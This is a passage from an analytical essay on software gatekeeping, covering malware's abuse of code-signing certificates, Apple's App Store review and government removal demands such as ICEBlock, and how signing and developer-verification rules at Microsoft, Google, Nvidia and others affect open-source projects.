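Both studies are now old. Zhao and colleagues assembled a far larger collection of 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files, some from as late as October 2024. The total is a bit misleading, because more than half the files were adware or similar programs, and most of the actual malware had invalid signatures that Windows wouldn't accept. About 228,000 malware samples used a total of 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted CAs.

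The team inferred causes from the reasons that CAs publish when they revoke certificates, and assigned the same causes to other certificates with the same holder. This explained only 536 of the 11,797, or less than 5%. Of those, 238 involved stolen keys and 298 involved stolen or invented identities. Kim and colleagues had found 72 cases of stolen keys and 27 of stolen or invented identities, so impostors seem to have become more common relative to thieves. However, CAs give reasons for only a minority of revocations, and nobody knows whether the explained cases resemble the rest.

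Getting caught also did not always stop a criminal from getting more certificates from the same CA. CAs are supposed to keep track of customers who sign suspect code and refuse them new certificates. In one case, Sectigo revoked two certificates that had been used to sign malware, and the same attacker obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities. Sectigo later revoked only seven of those 16.

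Microsoft also issues certificates. Zhao and colleagues found that malware used them unusually rarely, and suggested that Microsoft may have been highly effective at preventing abuse. Their data stop in 2024, and this conclusion did not hold for long.

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that, by May 2025, was selling signatures it obtained through Microsoft's own signing service. The group, which Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity check, and it created more than a thousand certificates. Customers paid $5,000 to $9,000, sent in their malware, and got it back with a valid signature. Some of the malware posed as a Microsoft Teams installer and delivered ransomware.

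Each of these certificates was valid for only 72 hours. A short validity period limits the damage from a stolen key, but it did little to stop a group that could keep applying for new certificates.

Microsoft revoked the certificates, sued, and seized the group's website. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the signed malware had infected thousands of machines, and that the group responded to the pressure by trying to move its customers to another company's signing service. Windows trusts many certificate authorities, so a criminal who can't fool one can try another.

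### What the check is worth

The best argument for identity checks is that they make crime more expensive. Fox Tempest advertised its product as EV signing and charged two or three times what EV certificates had cost on the forums in 2017. That increase is what one would expect if false identities had become harder to get, although a signing service isn't quite the same product as a certificate, and two sets of prices don't establish a trend. A charge of $9,000 would put off an amateur, but it is a minor expense for a ransomware group that takes in millions.

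Charging everyone higher fees doesn't seem to reduce abuse. Zhao and colleagues compared the ten largest certificate authorities (CAs) and found no significant relationship between what a CA charged for a certificate and how many of its certificates criminals had abused. With such a small sample, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

A certificate is a weak way to trace a signer, because the name on it tends to belong to a victim of theft or a shell company. Investigators can still use a false name if it turns up repeatedly. Kozák and colleagues used shared certificates and publisher names to link 157 malware families into one cluster, which accounted for 94% of their signed samples.

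A CA can also revoke a certificate, which can invalidate everything a criminal signed with it. This is an advantage over blocking files one at a time, but CAs had revoked only about 18% of the certificates used to sign malware in Zhao and colleagues' collection.

None of these studies can show how many attacks the checks prevented. They all start from detected malware, so they leave out undetected signed malware and criminals who gave up when applying for a certificate. They also count files and certificates rather than victims.

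Only 7.5% of the malware that Kozák and colleagues collected had a correct signature, and *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of malware for Apple's Macs, found certificates from trusted CAs on just 6.4% of malicious files. These figures could mean that most criminals can't get a certificate, or that they don't bother because enough people will click through a warning and run an unsigned program anyway. If a gate refused all unsigned code, criminals could no longer rely on those people, but it's hard to say how many more would then try to get a certificate.

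## App store review and the interests that bend it

The iPhone refuses to run unapproved code, while Windows usually only warns about it. In most countries an ordinary owner can install apps only from Apple's App Store, and Apple reviews every app before listing it. So Apple knows much more about the programs it approves than a certificate authority does. It also has many more grounds for refusing a program, some of which have little to do with malware.

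Capture of app store review has been commercial, when Apple protects its own income or holds back competitors, and political, when a government gets Apple to exclude something the government dislikes, often under a rule written for another purpose. Political capture can be hard to identify because a company that obeys an openly passed law isn't obviously captured, even if the law is bad.

### One app's way through review

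In early 2025 Joshua Aaron, a developer in Texas, wrote ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Other users within five miles got an alert. Aaron later sued federal officials over the app's removal, and EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the digital-rights group that helps to represent him, describes how the app got into the store in the first place. This is Aaron's side of the story, but the stages are the usual ones:

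1. Aaron already had a paid developer account with Apple, in his company's name.
2. In February he finished the app and submitted it through Apple's developer website.
3. Apple reviewed it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026), Apple uses a mix of human reviewers and AI for this. They look for crashes and unfinished features as well as violations of Apple's guidelines.
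4. Apple rejected the app. A developer at this point can ask questions, change the app and resubmit it, or appeal. Aaron exchanged messages with Apple and had several video calls, some with its lawyers, in which he compared ICEBlock to the speed-trap warnings in Apple's own Maps app.
5. Apple approved the app in April, after about five weeks.

Few apps can get this much attention, because Apple handles about 25,000 submissions a day. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives these totals for the year:

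| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 (23%) |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed from the store | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 |
| Apps restored after an appeal | 423 (1.6% of appeals) |

Apple often approves apps after first rejecting them, although the 387,087 such cases presumably include both apps that developers fixed and rejections that Apple reversed.

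Removal is much harder to reverse. Apple explains the 1.6% success rate by saying that it removes most of these apps for fraud or illegality, so most appeals deserve to fail. This is plausible, since a scammer loses nothing by appealing, but the rate would also be this low if Apple rarely admitted mistakes, and Apple hears the appeals against its own decisions. Developers whose accounts Apple had closed did slightly better, winning 499 of 10,127 appeals.

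EU law also requires Apple to run a formal complaint system for developers. In the year to July 2025, Apple received 48 complaints and took an average of four days to process each one, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

### What Apple's figures say about fraud

Apple has a serious case that its review protects people. In 2025 it removed 90,608 apps and closed 192,702 developer accounts for fraud, and it stopped more than a billion attempts to create fake accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Apple Blocks Over 2 Million Apps in 2025 Fraud Crackdown*). Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple says it blocked $2.2B in fraud on the App Store* adds that reviewers cited more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and 371,000 for spam. Even if Apple were wrong about a large share of these, review would still have kept out many apps that nobody should want.

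A human reviewer can also catch things that no signature check would, such as an app that imitates a bank and asks for a password but contains no malicious code.

The figures are less useful for judging how much safer iPhone owners are as a result. They count what Apple stopped, and MacRumors points out that deceptive apps still occasionally get through. The categories of rejection are also a poor guide to danger, because the privacy rules come under "Legal" and "Safety" includes a ban on content that is merely in bad taste. About 1.35 million rejections cited the "Performance" guidelines, which cover crashes and unfinished apps among other things, and only 151,000 cited "Safety".

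Apple removed another 72,271 apps that year because they were outdated. Some of Apple's protection doesn't depend on having the only store. For example, Apple says it prevented $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions, but any store can refuse a stolen credit card.

There is good evidence that review stops fraud, but much weaker evidence that one company must do all the reviewing. A US judge reached roughly this conclusion in 2021, after hearing Apple's security argument at length.

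### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, added its own payment option to the game's iPhone version to avoid Apple's 30% commission. Apple removed the game from the App Store the same day, and Epic sued under antitrust law.

In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted much of Apple's security argument. She found that central distribution with human review made iPhones safer, mainly by stopping apps that trick their users, against which the phone's technical defences were less effective. She concluded that Apple had a legitimate reason for its restrictions, and Epic lost nine of its ten claims.

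But Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that only Apple's store could provide this protection. Apple's head of software had confirmed at trial that Apple could review an app and return it to the developer, who could distribute it directly or through another store. Apple already did something similar for Mac programs, with a lighter check. The judge was also unimpressed by the software head's testimony about how bad malware was on the Mac. She still didn't order Apple to open the iPhone to other distribution, because Epic hadn't shown that an alternative would work as well without much higher costs.

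Epic won its challenge to Apple's "anti-steering" rules, which stopped developers from telling customers inside an app that they could pay less elsewhere. IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) notes that the court found these rules violated California's Unfair Competition Law. The court ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying.

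Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase, Apple would take $2.70 instead of the normal $3, and the developer would have to pay someone else to process the payment, so developers had little or nothing to gain by using the links.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for what she called a wilful failure to comply, and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. Apple had claimed legal privilege over many ordinary business documents. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, some of them helped to reveal the company's internal decisions. One of these decisions concerned the warning customers would see when they followed a link out of an app. The contempt order, which Apple (2026) reprints with its petition to the Supreme Court, quotes an employee who favoured the words "external website" because they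 sounded scary and executives would love them.

This is very clear evidence of commercial capture. A security warning is useful because people assume it was written to keep them safe, but this one was written at least partly to protect the commission.

The case has since narrowed. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider what commission Apple could charge (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). Apple asked the Supreme Court to pause the ruling, but Justice Elena Kagan refused without waiting for Apple's reply to Epic, according to The Next Web (2026). On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear one question from Apple's appeal: whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the conduct at issue (U.S. Supreme Court,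 *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026).

Apple and Epic are still arguing over Apple's commission. In August, Apple proposed 15%, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Microsoft, Spotify and other companies backed Epic in November. The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December.

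However Epic's case against Apple is decided, Apple will still control which apps American iPhones accept. The six years of litigation have mostly been about what Apple may charge developers, and the only order Epic won leaves Apple's app review in place.

### Other stores in Europe, with Apple's check

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large online platforms, went further by requiring Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from outside its own store. Apple has had to allow other app stores since March 2024, and it later had to allow installation from developers' websites too.

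This divided the power to admit programs but left Apple with part of it. Another store can decide which apps to offer, but the store itself needs Apple's authorisation, according to Apple's *Operating an alternative app marketplace in the EU*. Each app also has to pass notarisation, which Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* defines as a "baseline review" that applies to all apps, wherever people get them, and focuses on security and privacy. heise online's *Despite EU rules* reports that the phone won't open an app if Apple refuses to notarise it.

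Apple argues that the law creates new openings for malware, fraud and illicit content. Its *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* presents notarisation as one of the protections that reduce these risks. Apple does the sort of review that Gonzalez Rogers had considered feasible, then returns the app for others to distribute.

The split partly works as intended. Apple bans pornography from the App Store, but in February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub reached European iPhones through an independent store, AltStore PAL. Apple had notarised the app, but objected loudly when the store's developers described it as "approved".

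Other decisions are harder to explain by security or privacy. In 2024 Apple refused to notarise Mini vMac, which imitates a Macintosh from the 1980s. In the notice quoted in *Mini vMac for iOS Rejected via Notarization* (Tsai, 2024), Apple based the refusal on the licence for its old Mac software. According to Heise online, Apple also objected to "Mac" and "Macintosh" in the name, and the app didn't contain the copyrighted system files, which users had to supply. An appeal failed. Apple may have had a good trademark claim, but any other company would have had to take such a claim to court, while Apple could stop the app from opening.

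Epic had a similar experience that year with its own European store, a direct competitor to Apple's. Apple rejected the store twice, saying its buttons and labels looked too much like Apple's own, then relented after Epic complained in public (PocketGamer.biz reported the reversal in an update to its story).

Apple can also use the check to enforce government rules in every store at once. In July 2025 it withdrew notarisation from iTorrent, a file-sharing app, so AltStore PAL could no longer offer it. Apple said it did this to comply with sanctions rules.

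AltStore's developer, Riley Testut, called the Mini vMac decision an abuse of notarisation and predicted that the European Commission would take tough action against Apple. Free-software campaigners have also complained about notarisation, as Tsai records in *FSF EU Notarization Complaint*. But the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for anti-steering rules much like the ones in Epic's case, not for notarisation.

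By January 2026 Apple and the European Commission were blaming each other for the lack of progress. MacRumors' *Apple Accuses European Commission of 'Political Delay Tactics' Over App Store Changes* (2026) quotes Apple's complaint that it had submitted a compliance plan in October and heard nothing back. Apple was responding to news that Setapp Mobile, one of the alternative stores, would close in February, which its owner blamed on complex business terms. So a store can have the legal right to admit apps and still fail because of the fees and contracts attached to it.

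### Removals at a government's request

Apple publishes the number of apps it removes after government demands. The total for 2025 was 2,045, and Russia accounted for 1,213 of them. Earlier figures come from heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report* and MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025):

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 12 | 171 | 1,213 |
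| Mainland China | 1,285 | at least 1,131 | 196 |
| South Korea | 103 | 79 | 108 |

Vietnam had 335 removals in 2025, India 54 and the United States 39. Most of these numbers don't show whether the demands were reasonable. In China, 1,067 of the removals in 2023 were games, and in South Korea nearly all were games with the wrong age rating. Those removals look like ordinary regulation, whatever one thinks of China's game licences. Russia's hundredfold increase in two years is more worrying, but the total doesn't show what the apps did.

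Apple removes an app only in the country whose government has jurisdiction. This limits the damage, but the people the government most wanted to keep the app from still lose access to it.

**VPN apps in China and Russia.** A virtual private network (VPN) can bypass a government's website blocks. In 2017 Apple began removing VPN apps from its Chinese store because China required VPN providers to have a licence. It later told two US senators that it had removed 674 that year. In July 2024 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had Apple remove some VPN apps from the Russian store, and Apple told the developers that their apps included content illegal in Russia. Both governments could cite a law, and their rules for foreign platforms give them further leverage. The apps stayed in other countries' stores.

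The app **HKmap.live** showed where people had seen police during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Apple removed it in October, a day after the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper attacked the company for carrying it. Apple said the app violated local law and that the Hong Kong police's cybercrime bureau had confirmed people were using it to ambush officers. No court order became public. The service's website still worked, and iPhone owners could add it to their home screens, as Tsai (2025) recalls in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*.

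In Russia's September 2021 election, opposition leader Alexei Navalny's movement used an app to recommend the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. Russian authorities demanded that Apple and Google remove it, citing a court ruling that had banned Navalny's organisations as extremist, and threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Both companies removed the app from their Russian stores on the first day of voting. It remained available in other countries, but that was of little use to voters in Russia.

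The legal basis in this case came from a court, but that court had outlawed the country's main opposition movement three months before an election. A rule requiring the gatekeeper to obey only formal legal orders wouldn't have protected this app.

### ICEBlock's removal

The 39 American removals in 2025 were all apps from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Apple removed them to comply with a law Congress had passed against their distribution, then restored them in February after an executive order from President Trump. The figure does not include ICEBlock.

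By the start of October 2025, more than a million people had signed up for ICEBlock. On October 2, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that the government had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it that day. The notice Aaron received, which EFF's complaint reproduces, cited information from law enforcement and a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", though that guideline seems a poor fit for a map.

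The guideline covers content "likely to" harm a targeted group, but Apple's notice cited information that "can be used to" harm officers. EFF points out that this is a far lower standard, and the speed-trap warnings in Apple Maps might not pass it. Aaron replied immediately that the app hadn't changed since Apple's lawyers examined it. Apple repeated its reason the next day without identifying the agency or disclosing what the agency had said.

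Apple said it removed ICEBlock because it was worried about officers' safety. A gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas in September, killing two detainees. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple acted on concerns after this shooting, including the administration's. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asserted in a letter to Apple that the gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents. EFF maintains that officials never produced evidence that the app was responsible. Tsai, who was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long, notes in Apple's favour that the company already banned apps for reporting drink-driving checkpoints.

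Officials in the United States may ask a company to remove something, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce it. Nobody has published the communications between the Justice Department and Apple, so it's hard to say whether officials asked Apple to remove ICEBlock or coerced it. Apple's lawyers had approved the app after five weeks, and Apple kept it up through three months of public criticism, then removed it on the day of a private demand. From that sequence alone, I would not rule out that Apple honestly changed its mind after Dallas, but the timing supports Aaron's account.

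In a closely related case, Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE activity, disappeared from the App Store in the same period, and its developer sued. The Indiana Lawyer reports that Judge Jorge Alonso found the officials' "thinly veiled threats" sufficient evidence that the developer was likely to win. He ordered the government to stop pressuring Apple. In November 2026 the government settled and accepted a permanent injunction, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The injunction binds the government but not Apple, which can still keep the app out of its store.

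### Whether a second route would have helped

Critics of Apple often argue that such pressure works because Apple controls the only route for distributing iPhone apps. ICEBlock fits this argument well. EFF explains that an American developer has no practical way to distribute an iPhone app to the public without Apple's approval. Jailbreaking, which removes the phone's restrictions, works only on some older models and makes the phone less secure.

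People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it, but Allyn (2025) notes that Aaron could no longer send them updates. Anyone who replaced their phone lost the app, including Aaron. Apple could have gone further, since it can also stop installed software from running. It did this to Facebook's internal apps in 2019 by withdrawing their certificate.

Android is a useful comparison because its owners can install apps from outside Google's store, although Google is introducing identity checks for the developers of those apps too. This alternative made less difference than one might expect, since Google removed Red Dot, an app similar to ICEBlock, from its store the same day Apple acted. Google cited its own policies and said the Justice Department hadn't approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025).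 But Bondi testified a few days later that the department had spoken with both companies.

Aaron abandoned an Android version of ICEBlock because he expected Google to reject it. He could have offered the file on a website, but most Android owners get their apps from Google's store, and an app that alerts people to nearby sightings isn't much use if hardly anyone nearby has it. The Navalny app also disappeared from both Apple's and Google's stores. An app store can attract pressure even when people are free to get apps elsewhere, as long as most of them use the store.

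Web services were harder to shut down than apps. HKmap.live kept its website after Apple removed its app from the App Store. Fortune (2025) reports that StopICE.Net, an American service for reporting ICE activity, had more than 500,000 subscribers just after ICEBlock's removal. The Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed Meta for data about the group's Instagram account, but the group challenged the subpoena, which was then on hold until a judge could hear the case. Officials who wanted to stop StopICE.Net had to pursue its organisers through the courts, where the organisers could defend themselves.

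These are only a few cases, and the services differed in more than how they reached people, so the evidence supports only a limited version of the critics' claim. When an app must pass a single mandatory review, one decision can cut off nearly all new users in a day. A second route gives the developer an alternative if people already know how to use it. The web is less useful as that alternative in China and Russia, where the state also blocks websites and the VPN apps that could get around the blocks must pass Apple's review.

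## How signing rules exclude open-source developers

A company that wants its software on a gated device can usually find somebody to open the account, send the documents and answer the gatekeeper's emails. Open-source projects, which publish their source code and let anyone change and redistribute it, often have nobody to do this work, and even a program with millions of users may depend on one volunteer working in their spare time.

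Better staffing wouldn't solve the whole problem, because an open-source licence lets everyone change a program, but a signature covers only one exact file. If a laptop owner changes one line of an encryption program and rebuilds it, a strict gate will refuse the result even though the licence allows the change.

Gates also tend to be designed for programs whose author, builder and signer are the same party or at least have contracts with each other. In open source they may be strangers. One person publishes the code, and a distribution such as Debian builds it and signs the result with its own key, without needing the author's permission. Other contributors may be known only by a nickname, and someone who writes tools for evading censorship may have good reason to hide their name. A rule that ties each program to one verified person requires one of these people to take that role, and that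 person may be unable or unwilling to do so.

The big Linux distributions got around part of this with shim, which Microsoft signs for them. Most small projects have no such arrangement.

### Four suspended accounts at Microsoft

Because Microsoft signs new Windows kernel drivers itself, a developer needs an account in its Windows Hardware Program to release one. In early 2026 Microsoft suspended the accounts behind the disk encryption program VeraCrypt, the VPN tools WireGuard and Windscribe, and the memory tester MemTest86. The suspensions affected companies (Windscribe and the maker of MemTest86) as well as volunteers.

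The suspensions followed an identity rule that took effect on October 16, 2025. According to It's FOSS's *Microsoft Locked Out VeraCrypt, WireGuard, and Windscribe from Pushing Windows Updates*, the rule applied to everyone in the programme who hadn't completed verification since April 2024. They had 30 days from Microsoft's notice to submit a government ID, and the name on it had to match the account's primary contact. Microsoft suspended accounts that missed the deadline or failed the check.

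VeraCrypt's developer, Mounir Idrassi, went public at the end of March. He had used the account to get both drivers and boot loaders signed. He reported receiving no warning or explanation, and only automated replies when he asked for help. Heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reports that WireGuard was about to release its first major Windows update in four years when its creator, Jason Donenfeld, found that the new driver couldn't be signed. Both projects could still release updates for Mac and Linux, but Windows users could only keep using the versions they had, with any flaws left unfixed.

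CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Bans Developer Accounts of High-Profile Open-Source Projects* quotes the message that came with the ban: "There are no appeals available, we have closed your application." Donenfeld found that he could appeal, but only through a support ticket, which required an active account to open. He submitted a ticket through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and learned that a decision could take up to 60 days. He asked what would have happened if criminals had been exploiting a critical flaw in WireGuard at the time.

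Microsoft responded in much less than 60 days once the story spread on social media. Windows Central's *Not every 'WTF micro$oft' moment is a slam dunk* recounts that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, helped bring the story to the attention of Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows division. Davuluri said Microsoft had contacted both developers and that they should be "back up and running soon". Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, emailed them personally to get the accounts unblocked.

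Microsoft said it had sent emails, shown banners and issued reminders since October. Hanselman said that "sometimes it's just check emails and verify your accounts". That may be true for some of the developers, and Donenfeld attributed the episode to excessive bureaucracy rather than malice. But heise online points out that people who write only software might not have realized that mail about a "Hardware Program" concerned them. Inattention also seems unlikely to explain the problem at Windscribe, which said it had held a verified account for more than eight years and had spent over a month trying to fix the problem before it complained in public.

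Microsoft had good reason to check identities again, since criminals had used accounts in this programme to get malicious drivers signed. Its worse mistake was leaving wrongly suspended developers with no ordinary way to regain access. An executive can step in personally to help the developer of a famous program, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how many developers of obscure ones lost their accounts in the same round of checks.

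### Registering Android apps with Google

Google is introducing an identity rule for Android that will affect far more developers. Until now, Android owners could install apps from a website or an independent store even if the developer had no relationship with Google. Under the new rule, the normal installation method will work only for apps that a verified developer has registered. The rule covers "certified" devices, which come with Google's apps and services.

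Google doesn't review the app itself when it verifies a developer. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the process to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. EFF asks why Google needs to see a driver's licence to judge whether an app is safe. Google says the check is instead meant to make it harder for someone to return with another harmful app after Google has removed the first.

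A developer who distributes apps only outside Google's store registers each one as follows, according to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*:

1. The developer opens an account and proves their identity.
2. They enter the app's package name, the unique identifier (such as com.example.notes) by which Android recognizes it.
3. They enter the fingerprint of their signing certificate, which is a hash of it.
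4. If the app already exists, they put a short code from Google inside a copy, sign the copy with their private key and upload it. This proves that they have the key without revealing it.

Google offers a lighter account for students and hobbyists, and leaves a way to install apps that nobody has registered:

| Route | What the developer provides | Who can install the app | What the user has to do |
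|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | Proof of identity and $25; organisations also need a business number, which can take 28 days to get | Anyone | Nothing new |
| Limited account | No government ID or fee | Up to 50 devices | Accept an invitation |
| No registration | Nothing | Anyone, but not through stores that enforce the rule | Use the "advanced flow", or install from a computer |

*Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google raised the limit for the middle route from 20 devices to 50. Fifty devices is plenty for a class or a family, but not for a program that its author wants to offer to the public.

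Enforcement began on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Seven stores take part: Google Play and the stores of six phone makers, including Samsung and Xiaomi (Forsythe 2026, *Android developer verification*, a post on Google's developer blog). The worldwide rollout starts with the same seven stores in January 2027 and extends to every source of apps over the following months.

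The advanced flow is a form of owner override, and Google has made it slow on purpose. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists what the owner has to do:

1. Find the setting for unverified developers in the phone's developer options and turn it on.
2. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure to make the change.
3. Restart the phone.
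4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow unverified apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

The delay is meant to defeat scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing a malicious app while they are still on the phone. A day's wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody. The wait annoys experienced owners, but those who choose "indefinitely" shouldn't have to repeat it on the same device. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that installing an app from a computer with Android's developer tools involves no wait.

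The wait is a more serious problem for a developer who stays unregistered, because every new user has to go through it. Someone who wants to try a bus timetable app is unlikely to come back for it the next day.

Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, a campaign page against the rule, adds that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services instead of the operating system. Google could therefore tighten or remove this override by updating Play Services, without releasing a new version of Android. The campaign's claim that the rule has "no opt-out" is wrong now that the advanced flow is available, but its worry about who controls that option is reasonable, given that Microsoft stopped requiring an off switch for Secure Boot.

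### What Google's figures support

Google justifies the rule mainly by saying that apps downloaded from the internet are a much larger source of malware than Google Play. When it announced the rule in August 2025, it said they accounted for more than 50 times as much. It later raised the figure to "over 90 times", according to a statement that a commenter called creatonez quotes on a copy of the forum Hacker News.

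Even if the ratio is exactly right, it doesn't show how much malware the rule would prevent, which depends on how many of the criminals would be unable or unwilling to register. The trade in code-signing certificates suggests that many would find a stolen identity, at some cost, although needing a new one after each removal should slow them down. The ratio also depends on what Google counts as malware. creatonez complains that elderly people's phones fill up with Google Play apps that show pop-up advertisements over other apps. Such apps can make a phone miserable to use whether or not Google counts them as malware.

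The ratio also groups together all sources outside Google Play, including files that scammers send by text message and apps from careful open-source stores, with no separate figure for the stores.

Google also reports that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs. This is good evidence that most people will notice nothing, but much weaker evidence about small developers, because a few hugely popular apps can account for most installs. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the best-known store for open-source Android apps, F-Droid, had about 3,800 apps in 2025, roughly 0.2% of Google Play's 1.8 million or so. F-Droid's apps presumably also have fewer users on average, so all of them could stay unregistered without bringing Google's figure below 99%.

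### Whose key signs an F-Droid app

F-Droid's objection is about who would register. When a developer publishes an app's source code, F-Droid's volunteers check that it is open source and has no undisclosed advertising or tracking. F-Droid then builds the app from that code on its own machines and usually signs it with its own key. Without needing to know who wrote the app, users therefore know that it matches the published code, which Google's identity check doesn't establish.

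Google's rule links a package name to a developer and a key, but the same app may exist in two versions with different keys. Google gives priority to the key with more than half of all known installs. Suppose the author's version of an app has 1,000 installs and F-Droid's has 100. The author can register the name, and F-Droid would have to ask Google for permission to use it. Google's *Registering Android package names* warns that Google may reject such a request. If the numbers were reversed, F-Droid would have priority and the author would have to ask.

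F-Droid doesn't want to register the names of other people's apps itself, arguing that this would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights" to those apps. It also says it can't force independent contributors to register with Google. marcH (2025), an LWN reader who quoted the first argument in a comment, found this confusing and asked whether there was really no F-Droid developer willing to register.

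Authors who are willing to register have some options. One is a reproducible build, where anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. F-Droid can then check the author's file against its own build and distribute it with the author's signature. Gultsch (2026), who develops the chat app Conversations, distributes both of their apps on F-Droid this way. Such an author can register that one key and continue distributing their apps. But many programs need extra work to build reproducibly, because the build process adds details such as the date or the order of files on the disk.

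An author can also add more keys to a name they have registered. When another store signs the app, Google's procedure is for the author to send that store a copy containing Google's code, then upload the signed copy as proof. Google's example is Samsung's store, but the same method looks feasible for F-Droid, and Google has published a separate guide for apps on open-source registries.

Alternatively, F-Droid could give its versions their own package names rather than claim anyone else's. There is a good argument that people who rebuild someone else's app should do this anyway, so that two different files never share a name. But Android treats an app with a new package name as a new app, so existing users would have to reinstall it and move their data. F-Droid would also have to register thousands of apps under its own verified identity and be accountable to Google for all of them.

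This leaves apps whose developers are anonymous, have stopped maintaining them, or refuse on principle to show Google their ID. It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* reports that IzzyOnDroid, a store that distributes files signed by their developers, faces the same fate as F-Droid. That seems too pessimistic for apps whose developers are willing to verify their identity, since they already hold their own signing keys, but it's correct for the rest.

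F-Droid predicted in 2025 that the rule would end the project in its current form. A year later it was preparing version 2.0, its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). F-Droid isn't among the seven stores where enforcement began, so this doesn't refute the prediction. The prediction can't be properly tested until 2027, when Google extends the rule to every source of apps.

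### Nvidia's signed firmware and the Nouveau driver

An open-source program can also depend on a signed component that only one company can supply. Nouveau is a Linux driver for Nvidia's graphics chips that its developers wrote largely by working out for themselves how the hardware behaved. A graphics chip contains several small processors with their own firmware, and Nouveau's developers also wrote some of that firmware for older chips.

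With the second generation of its Maxwell chips, launched in 2014, Nvidia began to require its own signature on the firmware for important functions. The chips wouldn't accept firmware written for those functions by the developers of Nouveau, the open-source driver for Nvidia cards, so the developers had to wait for Nvidia to release signed files they could use. In 2016 Nvidia released enough for Nouveau to use the chips' 3D graphics, but not the firmware that controls clock speeds. With Nouveau, the cards therefore stayed at their low startup speed and ran games at a fraction of their normal performance.

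Nobody had banned Nouveau or rejected an application from it. Nvidia's own driver worked at full speed, so the company had little commercial reason to hurry.

Nouveau's support for newer chips improved after Nvidia moved much of its own driver's work into firmware for a newer processor on the chip, called the GSP. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver for chips from the Turing generation (2018) onwards, which relies on this firmware. Nouveau's developers added support for the same signed firmware in Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, so Nouveau can now run these chips at proper speeds. The change didn't help owners of second-generation Maxwell chips or the Pascal chips that followed them, because those chips don't have a GSP.

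The newer arrangement is much better for users, but it gives Nouveau's developers less control over the hardware. The GSP firmware does work that used to happen in the driver, where anyone could read and alter it. If the firmware has a bug, the developers can report it to Nvidia or work around it, but they can't install a corrected version.

### A browser without a Widevine licence

Makers of small browsers have a similar problem with Widevine, Google's copy-protection component. Netflix and many other streaming services encrypt their video, and Widevine decrypts it inside the browser. A browser maker needs Google's agreement to include Widevine, and a browser that can't play Netflix is hard to recommend.

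Samuel Maddock was building Metastream, an open-source browser for watching videos with friends, and asked Google for a licence. He reported in a 2019 blog post that Google replied after four months with an apology and the explanation that "we're not supporting an open source solution like this".

This has some logic, because copy protection works only if viewers can't alter the software that handles the video, and anyone can alter an open-source browser to save a copy. But Mozilla has Widevine for Firefox, which is also open source, presumably because Mozilla is an established organisation that Google can hold to a contract. Maddock later offered Metastream as an extension for existing browsers, so that it could rely on a larger browser maker's licence.

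### GPLv3 and the right to install a changed version

Open-source developers have tried to use copyright law against signing rules. The Free Software Foundation's GNU General Public License (GPL) lets people use and change a program as long as they pass on the source code with any copies they distribute. In the early 2000s TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders, complied with version 2 of the licence by publishing its changes to Linux. But the recorder checked signatures and wouldn't run a version of Linux that its owner had modified.

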